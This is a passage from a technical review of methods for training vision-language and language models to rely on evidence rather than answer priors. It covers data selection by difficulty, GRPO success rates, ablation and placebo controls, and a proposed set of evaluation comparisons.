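In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from leaving out examples when training language models with DPO. They measured the difficulty of preference examples by training models on one half of a dataset and computing the loss on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits, and the difficulty ranking was consistent from run to run. They then trained only on the easier half of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

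| Model | Score with all data, % | Score with the easier half, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.2 | 24.9 |

The scores are win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, which tests answers to general instructions. The researchers used the same test prompts to help choose the cutoff of one half, which may slightly inflate the method's scores, but scores on another benchmark also rose clearly. Shuffling the easy examples gave similar results to presenting them in order, so the gain again came from leaving out the harder ones.

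Gao and colleagues conclude that the excluded examples exceed the model's capacity, because the best share of a second dataset to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. They also argue that label errors are not the main cause, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of examples did not help. That test is weak, because swapping every pair can help only when more than half are mislabelled. If 30% were mislabelled, swapping them all would leave 70% mislabelled. Correcting labels one by one with a reward model is a better check, and it raised the two scores in the table by less than a point.

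Discarding difficult examples could also weaken reliance on evidence. An example whose answer contradicts the model's prior has a high loss if the model follows that prior, so the filter may remove the examples that require the evidence. Goyal, Baek and colleagues instead removed the examples that a model could best answer without the passage, which slowed the decline in context use. A win rate on general instructions would not show a drop in reliance on evidence.

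### Success rates in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, difficulty determines whether the model gets any signal from a question. Suppose k of the G answers in a group earn 1 and the rest earn 0, and write p = k/G. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

right answer: √((1 − p)/p), wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

The right answers together receive a push of G√(p(1 − p)), and the wrong answers receive an equal push in the opposite direction. The sizes of the two pushes add up to 8 when four of eight answers are right, and to 5.3 when only one is. A uniform group, with answers all right or all wrong, gives no signal because each reward equals the mean. (Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to a contrastive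 loss with weights that adapt during training, so a uniform group lacks either the positives or the negatives to contrast.

A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets no signal from a near-miss pair, although this is the pair it most needs to learn from. All eight of its answers to the original are right, and all eight to the near-miss are wrong. Even if it says "yes" 98% of the time, each group has only a 15% chance of containing both right and wrong answers. The ordinary loss for labelled answers avoids this problem because it penalises a confident wrong answer heavily.

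In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) kept only questions on which the model's current success rate fell within a chosen range, and replaced the others to keep every batch the same size. The table gives the average score of Qwen2.5-3B on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Success rates kept | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
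| All except 0 | 24.9 |
| All except 1 | 24.2 |
| All except 0 and 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

Training on questions with intermediate success rates tended to give higher scores, but differences of about 1.4 points may be chance. Replacing questions with a success rate of 0 lowered the score by that much, which should not happen because those questions carry no signal about correctness. Estimating difficulty once, before training, gave scores of 26.3 to 28.4%.

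Bae and colleagues also offer a proof that a success rate of p = 1/2 is best. They measure what can be learned from a question by the divergence between the starting model and the best model that a drift penalty of strength β allows. They claim this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 1/2. The bound is wrong as stated. At p = 1/2 and β = 1 it equals 0.125, but their own formula for the divergence, log(1 − p + pe^(1/β)) − p/β, gives 0.120. The bound and the formula nearly agree when β is large, but at β = 0.1 the divergence peaks at 6.7 near p = 0.1 and is only 4.3 at p = 1/2. The advantage formula is a better argument for questions of intermediate difficulty, though it measures only the size of the push and not what the model learns from it.

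Filtering also takes computation, because the model must answer the questions that the filter then discards. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same budget of generated tokens. They used the model's internal activations to predict its success rate on 24 candidate questions before it wrote any answers, then trained it on the six with predicted rates closest to 1/2 and two chosen at random. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 1.7 points for one small model and 0.8 for another, with no significant gain for the other four. Discarding uniform groups after generating them lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

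The filter tended to help when the candidates' average predicted success rate was below 1/2, so that choosing questions near 1/2 meant choosing easier ones. The gain disappeared in both models when the filter aimed for a success rate of 0.25 instead. The results did not support the usual explanation for such gains, that filtering supplies more groups with both right and wrong answers. The share of these groups rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate, even where accuracy did not improve.

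Much of the benefit came from faster learning. In the first model, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training ran twice as long, and doubling the learning rate without any filter worked just as well. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur likewise found that curricula help mainly when training is short.

### A margin that follows the model

A loss can also adjust to the model's progress without dropping examples in advance. AHNPL, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning*, fine-tunes CLIP with altered captions. For an image I, its caption T and an altered caption T′, one part of the loss is

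max(0, S(I, T′) − S(I, T) + M)

where S is similarity and M is the average gap S(I, T) − S(I, T′) over the batch at the previous step. If the average gap was 0.05, a caption pair with a gap of 0.08 adds nothing and one with a gap of 0.02 adds 0.03. The model therefore trains on whichever pairs are currently below average, and the standard rises as it improves.

The rule takes no account of why a pair is below average. A false negative stays below average however accurate the model becomes, so the model keeps training on it at full strength. The rule can also miss errors at the start of training. If the model initially scores the altered captions 0.05 higher on average, M is −0.05, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by only 0.02 adds nothing to this part of the loss.

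In the ablation, adding the margin terms to training with altered captions raised accuracy on SugarCrepe from 80.3% to 87.5%, but lowered it on the relation half of ARO from 81.6% to 80.1% and on a third caption benchmark, VALSE, from 74.2% to 72.7%. The full method, with its further loss terms, scored highest on all three benchmarks. Its 93.6% on SugarCrepe in the ablation is hard to reconcile with its 87.4% on replaced words in the main results. These benchmarks have no second correct caption, so a larger margin could come from the model detecting alterations better.

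### What a schedule for near-miss pairs could use

None of these studies measured reliance on evidence. They report recognition accuracy, win rates, mathematics scores or the choice between two captions, and a model could improve on some of these by using a better shortcut. Their methods could be tried on pairs, but a model's success on the two members of a pair does not show why the pair is difficult.

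| Success on original | Success on near-miss | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | The model uses the evidence, or a shortcut that separates the two inputs |
| 50% | 50% | It is guessing |
| 98% | 2% | It follows the answer prior, it cannot detect the difference, or the near-miss is a false negative |

Selecting individual questions with success rates near 50% keeps those the model guesses on, but discards pairs in which it answers one question correctly 98% of the time and the other 2%. Selecting pairs by their average success rate keeps both kinds, because the average is 50% in either case. It also keeps the false negatives, so the labels still need an independent check like the one used for VQA v2.

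When a model fails on a correctly labelled pair, a less similar partner can help distinguish the remaining explanations. For example, a model might miss a thin rim of fluid. If it also says "yes" for the clear scan when the partner has a large effusion, it is probably following the prior. If it handles the large effusion but still calls a scan with a thin rim clear, the detail may be too fine for it at this stage. Those finer pairs could wait until later, much as the ring of negatives narrows during training. In reinforcement learning, a short round of ordinary training on labelled pairs could first make the model's answers vary, so that groups of its answers contain both successes and failures.

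Starting with coarse pairs is also risky because they offer more shortcuts, and a model that has learned one early gets little training signal to detect the fluid later. A fair trial would compare the schedule with the same pairs in random order, using the same amount of compute and tuning the learning rate for both. It would test both models on held-out pairs together with hard positives.

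## Tests that separate reliance on evidence from a shortcut

The simplest way to test whether a model uses an image is to remove it. If accuracy does not change, the model did not need the image. If accuracy falls, the model may have used the image, but it may also just behave differently when an image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that training data never contain absent or mismatched images, so training does little to settle what a model should do when the image is missing. Training loss cannot replace a test, because a model that ignores images can reach almost the same loss as one that uses them.

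Different ways of removing an image can also give different results. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) had models choose actions from images. SmolVLM, a small model, kept its choice 90.3% of the time when the real image was replaced with a blank one, but only 9.7% of the time when it was given no image. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three larger models kept their choice. The first column of figures is for a second run on the identical image.

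| Model | Identical image | Blank image | Another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.9 | 39.6 | 33.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 20.8 |

Kimi K3 often changes its choice when the image is blank, but it does so about as often when nothing has changed, so those changes may not be a reaction to the blank image. MiniCPM always changed its choice when the image was blank but kept it for almost every swapped scene. Unless the same action was right in nearly every scene, MiniCPM responds to the presence of an image and hardly at all to what the image shows. A removal test alone would have suggested that it depends completely on the image.

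Shuffling an image destroys its layout but preserves colour and texture, which may be enough to answer a question about a tissue sample. Swapping in another real image keeps the input natural, but someone has to determine the right answer for the new image. Zafar and colleagues replaced images with their nearest neighbours and found that four models, not including CORAL, lost at most 6.5 points of accuracy on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. They take this as a sign that the models make little use of medical images. However, similar scans often have the same right answer, and when they do, even a model that read every scan perfectly would lose little accuracy.

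Hard positives catch the opposite fault, a model that reacts to every alteration.

### Removing a retrieved passage

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) applied similar tests to retrieved text. The tests gave a language model five passages per question, then removed one, duplicated it, or replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, Qwen3-8B answered 58.5% correctly with the original passages. Accuracy fell to 28.5% after a removal and 27.0% after a replacement, but did not change after a duplication. In a separate run without any passages, it was 22.0%. GPT-5.2 was more accurate with the original passages and showed the same pattern.

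The model clearly depended on these passages. The drop in accuracy is probably larger than it would be for a randomly chosen passage, because Jain and Vedam preferred passages that the model reported using and the dataset marked as support. None of the changes made a different answer correct, so the test can't show whether the model would follow the evidence to a new answer. Accuracy was 35.4% whether the replacement was random, similar or very similar to the original, on about 99 questions each.

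A test that removes one passage at a time can miss evidence. For 51 questions with two supporting passages, removing either one lowered the F1 score (here, word overlap with the right answer) by 0.205 or 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the sum of the two. In 13.7% of these questions, neither removal changed the answer but removing both made it wrong, so this test would have counted both passages as unnecessary. The same could happen with a chest X-ray that shows fluid on both sides.

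### What CORAL's scores add up to

Whether a model appears to rely on images can depend heavily on the choice of score. Zafar and colleagues use the shuffled images to calculate two scores for CORAL, which was rewarded in training for changing its answer between similar images. The *visual reliance score* is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the shuffled one. The *visual hallucination rate* is the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one. CORAL more than halved this rate, which is the paper's clearest evidence of better grounding. But a model that ignores images would get the best possible rate, zero, because it gives the same answer both times.

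Let a be the share of questions that a model gets right with both images, b the share it gets right only with the real image, and c the share it gets right only with the shuffled one. Then

accuracy (real) = a + b, accuracy (shuffled) = a + c, reliance score = b − c

The hallucination rate is c, so adding it to the reliance score gives b. The published figures are enough to fill in every percentage in the table.

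| Questions the model gets | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both images (a) | 29.8 | 40.8 |
| Right with the real image only (b) | 26.8 | 22.5 |
| Right with the shuffled image only (c) | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Wrong with both | 29.4 | 30.7 |

The number of questions answered correctly only with the real image fell. The reliance score rose only because c shrank by more than b did. CORAL's higher accuracy came entirely from questions that it also got right with a shuffled image.

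This doesn't prove that CORAL relies less on images than the model it started from. The starting model reasons at length, and some of its answers may change by chance. If chance changes are as likely to turn a wrong answer right as the reverse, they add equally to b and c, and subtracting one from the other removes them. Measured that way, reliance rose by 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Testing a harmless alteration, such as a slightly darker print, would measure how often chance changes occur. Repeating the same image would not, because the test always took each model's most likely output.

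Zafar and colleagues attribute the lower hallucination rate to the training bonus, which discourages giving the same wrong answer to different images. But the rate counts only questions on which the answer changes, so discouraging repeated answers should, if anything, raise it. The rate more likely fell because CORAL's answers had become steadier.

Another score, the visual benefit rate, is defined as the share of questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. In the results, it equals accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it for all four models, including 22.0% for the starting model and 12.5% for CORAL. Under the stated definition, that could happen only if no model ever got a question wrong with its image and right without it, so the column probably reports the plain difference. The main results table also omits the most relevant test, CORAL's accuracy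 on retrieved near-misses like those in its training.

### A placebo for training

A real gain on a good test doesn't show that the near-misses caused it. Medical trials handle this problem with a placebo, and Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran an equivalent control for two methods that train a model to base its answers on the image regions people consider important.

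Both methods measure how sensitive an answer a is to a region, using the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the region's features v_i:

S(a, v_i) = sum of the entries of ∇P(a), taken with respect to v_i

HINT penalises a model when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it when the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one. Each method raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP v2, a rearrangement of VQA v2 in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

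Shrestha and colleagues kept the training procedures and changed only the regions. They either inverted the human importance scores, so that the models learned to focus on irrelevant regions, or replaced the scores with random ones. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT, shifted test | SCR, shifted test | HINT, ordinary VQA v2 | SCR, ordinary VQA v2 |
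|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The choice of regions made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on the shifted test. Models trained on relevant regions and models trained on the other kinds were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions. Models trained on relevant regions did base their right answers on a relevant region more often, but only for 29.8% of right answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR.

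The gain came from losing the answer prior. Suppose "yes" is right for 80% of a type of question in training but only 20% in the test. A model that always says yes scores 20% on the test. If a disturbance makes it say yes only half the time, it scores 50% without learning anything about images. On an ordinary test, where yes is still right 80% of the time, the same change lowers its score from 80% to 50%. The trained models showed this pattern, with accuracy falling by 8 to 14 points on the training questions and by about 3 to 5 points on ordinary VQA v2.

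To confirm the explanation, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the regions altogether and added a loss term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether it is right or wrong:

L = BCE(scores, correct answers) + BCE(scores, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Adding the term for a fixed 1% of the training examples raised accuracy on the shifted test to 48.9%, and adding it for all the examples raised accuracy to 48.2%.

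It is less clear how this term makes a model forget. If an answer is right with frequency q, the combined loss is lowest at a score of q/2, so a model that minimized it would halve every score and still choose the same answer. The gain must come from how the term disturbs training. That doesn't weaken the control, because the term contains no information about which part of an image matters.

The obvious control for near-miss training is to pair each input with a random partner instead of a similar one, which shows whether the partner has to be similar. In the mDPO experiments, using a random partner removed almost all of the benefit of the image swap. This control is not a pure placebo, because a random image with a correctly labelled, different answer still encourages the model to use images. A run with random labels or rewards shows whether the procedure helps without any usable information.

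### When the test does not require the evidence

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that the shifted tests are at fault for the placebo result, which could otherwise suggest that training a model to use the right regions is pointless. A right answer should require both *grounding* (using the relevant part of the image) and correct reasoning about that part. Better grounding may not raise accuracy if the reasoning is poor, and higher accuracy shows better grounding only if the model can't answer the test questions correctly without it.

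One measure, which tests whether a model's answer depends on the objects marked as relevant, has been applied to several shifted tests. On one derived from GQA, a large dataset of questions about pictures, the baseline model from the placebo study answered 44.6% of questions correctly. Well-grounded answers made up 14.9 percentage points of this and poorly grounded answers 29.7, so two thirds of its correct answers did not depend on the relevant objects.

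Reich and Schultz then built a test that does require them. Their models receive each picture as a list of objects with names, attributes and positions, converted into numbers. To make a near-miss, they changed the object that gave the answer and left the question alone. For example, if the answer was "cat", they changed the cat's entry to another animal. Four trained models scored between 13.8 and 21.1% on 156,000 such questions, compared with 40 to 43% on the originals.

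Training on more accurate object lists raised these scores to between 58.7% and 64.4%, without near-misses or any change in the answer prior. Accuracy on the originals rose by less than 2 points. In ordinary training, the object detector's mistakes often made the evidence contradict the answer, so the question was a comparatively reliable cue. The linear model of Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues predicts the same effect, since noise in the evidence shifts weight to the shortcut. Familiarity may explain part of the gain, because the corrected training lists and the altered test lists both contain unusually clean entries.

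### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning has also produced a placebo result, though in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

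Memorisation is one explanation for the gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. Another explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each training step, strengthens behaviours the model already has. Researchers still disagree, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same answers with the same random rewards had different gains. The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as on which answers happen to earn a reward.

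CORAL, DeFacto, ProSR and Evidence-RL all started from Qwen models. An improvement over an untrained Qwen model is weak evidence that a particular reward worked. A run with random rewards or a second family of models would make that evidence stronger. The gains may still be real, since the models and tasks are different.

### Images that contradict the prior

Newer tests use images for which the answer prior is wrong. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, which pairs an ordinary image with an altered one that breaks an expectation, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. Models received the original alone, the altered image alone, or both together. The table shows four of the eight models, all from 2025. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last two give the change in points from showing the model both images instead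 of only the altered one.

| Model | Original: correct | Altered: correct | Altered: follows prior | Both: correct | Both: follows prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | +7.8 | −8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | +10.1 | −18.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | −8.0 | +6.9 |

Almost every wrong answer on an altered image was the one the prior suggests. The two accuracies also limit the share of pairs in which a model got both images right. If each original is counted once per altered version, that share is between 25.0% (78.3 + 46.7 − 100) and 46.7% for GPT-5, and between 12.9% and 31.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

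Seeing both images helped seven of the eight models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, however, prior-following fell by nearly twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the avoided errors became unclear answers rather than correct ones. Sun and colleagues also supplied crops or enlargements of the decisive region. The better of the two raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the change for the six open models ranged from −5.7 to +0.5 points, so showing them where to look was not enough.

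PriVE-Bench's prompts state the usual fact before the question, so its results reflect performance in a stress test, not everyday use. The benchmark also lacks hard positives, which would matter if developers trained on similar pairs. In its brain-scan questions, for example, the altered image contains a tumour region copied from another type of scan, and a model could learn to pass by detecting the copied patch.

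### Perceiving the evidence and using it

When a model gives the usual answer for an unusual image, it may have missed the unusual detail, or it may have registered it and followed the prior anyway. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, tried to tell these apart by sampling eight answers to each question from three models. The chance of at least one right answer was 15 to 22 points higher with eight samples than with one. For a picture of a floating chair, about one answer in eight correctly reported that its legs touched nothing, and the others described it as standing on the floor. The researchers conclude that the models perceive the evidence but the language part overrides it.

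Repeated sampling also produces right answers by luck. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right option by accident 10% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of doing so at least once in eight attempts. The measurement therefore needs a control, such as repeating the eight samples with a blank image. Single answers from these models were right about half the time, so even after a rise of 22 points, roughly a quarter of the questions had no right answer in eight attempts.

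A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Ling and colleagues fine-tuned only the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, on text alone. The text described scenes that contradict common knowledge, such as a strawberry of an unusual colour, and the right answer followed the description. Average accuracy on three benchmarks of unusual images rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of answers that followed the prior fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. The image encoder had not changed, so it must already have supplied the necessary information.

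A model that had only learned to pick the strange option would also improve on unusual images, but it would fail on ordinary ones. Accuracy on the ordinary images from two of the benchmarks changed by at most 0.3 points.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, reduced prior-following without training. They put 16 worked examples before each question, mixing ordinary and altered images and balancing the correct answers. Accuracy on altered images rose by 27.2 points for Qwen3-VL-235B and by 15.1 for the 32-billion-parameter version. On ordinary images, it rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 for the smaller one.

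This study included placebo controls. The table shows how accurately the smaller of these two models counted the legs of animals, some of which had been edited to have more or fewer legs.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Full examples | 54.4 |
| Unrelated examples of the same length | 43.5 |
| Images only | 38.9 |
| Blank images | 28.4 |

Unrelated examples produced about half of the gain, so only the rest depended on examples of the right task. In another control, Wang and colleagues used no examples and blocked the parts of the image that pointed to the prior, such as those identifying the animal as a peacock. Counting improved by 14.2 points, more than when they blocked the same number of random parts.

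The examples did not teach a missing skill, since they gave no consistent benefit when the task was to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, with no prior to overcome. They also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's counting accuracy on ordinary animals by 7 points, which suggests some overcorrection.

Researchers can also test whether a model's internal activations carry evidence from the input. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) altered activations linked to spatial relations and measured the effect on the output. In two models, the effect was 0.156 and 0.168 with the real image but within about 0.04 of zero with a blank one, so the activations carried information from the image.

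Better results after near-miss training could therefore mean that a model has learned to detect fluid in an X-ray, or that it could already detect the fluid and now acts on it. Testing the starting model with worked examples would help distinguish the two. If the trained model does no better than the starting model given those examples, training may have taught it nothing new about X-rays.

### A minimal set of tests

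A claim that near-miss training has worked needs at least these six comparisons.

| Comparison | Result if the model relies on the evidence | Fault that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | Right answer | Overcorrection against the prior |
| Near-misses with checked labels | New right answer | Following the prior |
| Hard positives | Same right answer | Reacting to any alteration |
| No evidence | "Cannot tell" | Guessing from the question |
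| Same training with random negatives | Lower scores than with near-misses | Gains from extra training or forgetting |
| Kinds of pair absent from training | Right answers for both members | Familiarity with one kind of edit |

The first three should be scored together, with credit only if the model answers the original, the near-miss and the hard positive correctly. A model that only follows its prior then scores zero, as does one that only detects changes. Random guessing scores 12.5% on yes-or-no questions and 1.6% with four options. The hard positives should come from the same editing process as the near-misses. If software paints out the fluid in one copy of a scan, it should repaint some other area in another copy and leave the fluid visible, so that traces of editing do not reveal the answer.

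Most models have not learned to decline when evidence is missing, so a guess in the fourth test does not by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut. The change in accuracy during training is more informative. For example, CORAL's accuracy rose more without any image than with the real one.

The random-negative run should use the same questions, number of steps and answer format as the near-miss run, and the test set should be large enough to detect a difference between the two. With 400 test questions, CORAL's gain in accuracy had a confidence interval almost 12 points wide. Halving that width would take about 1,600 questions.
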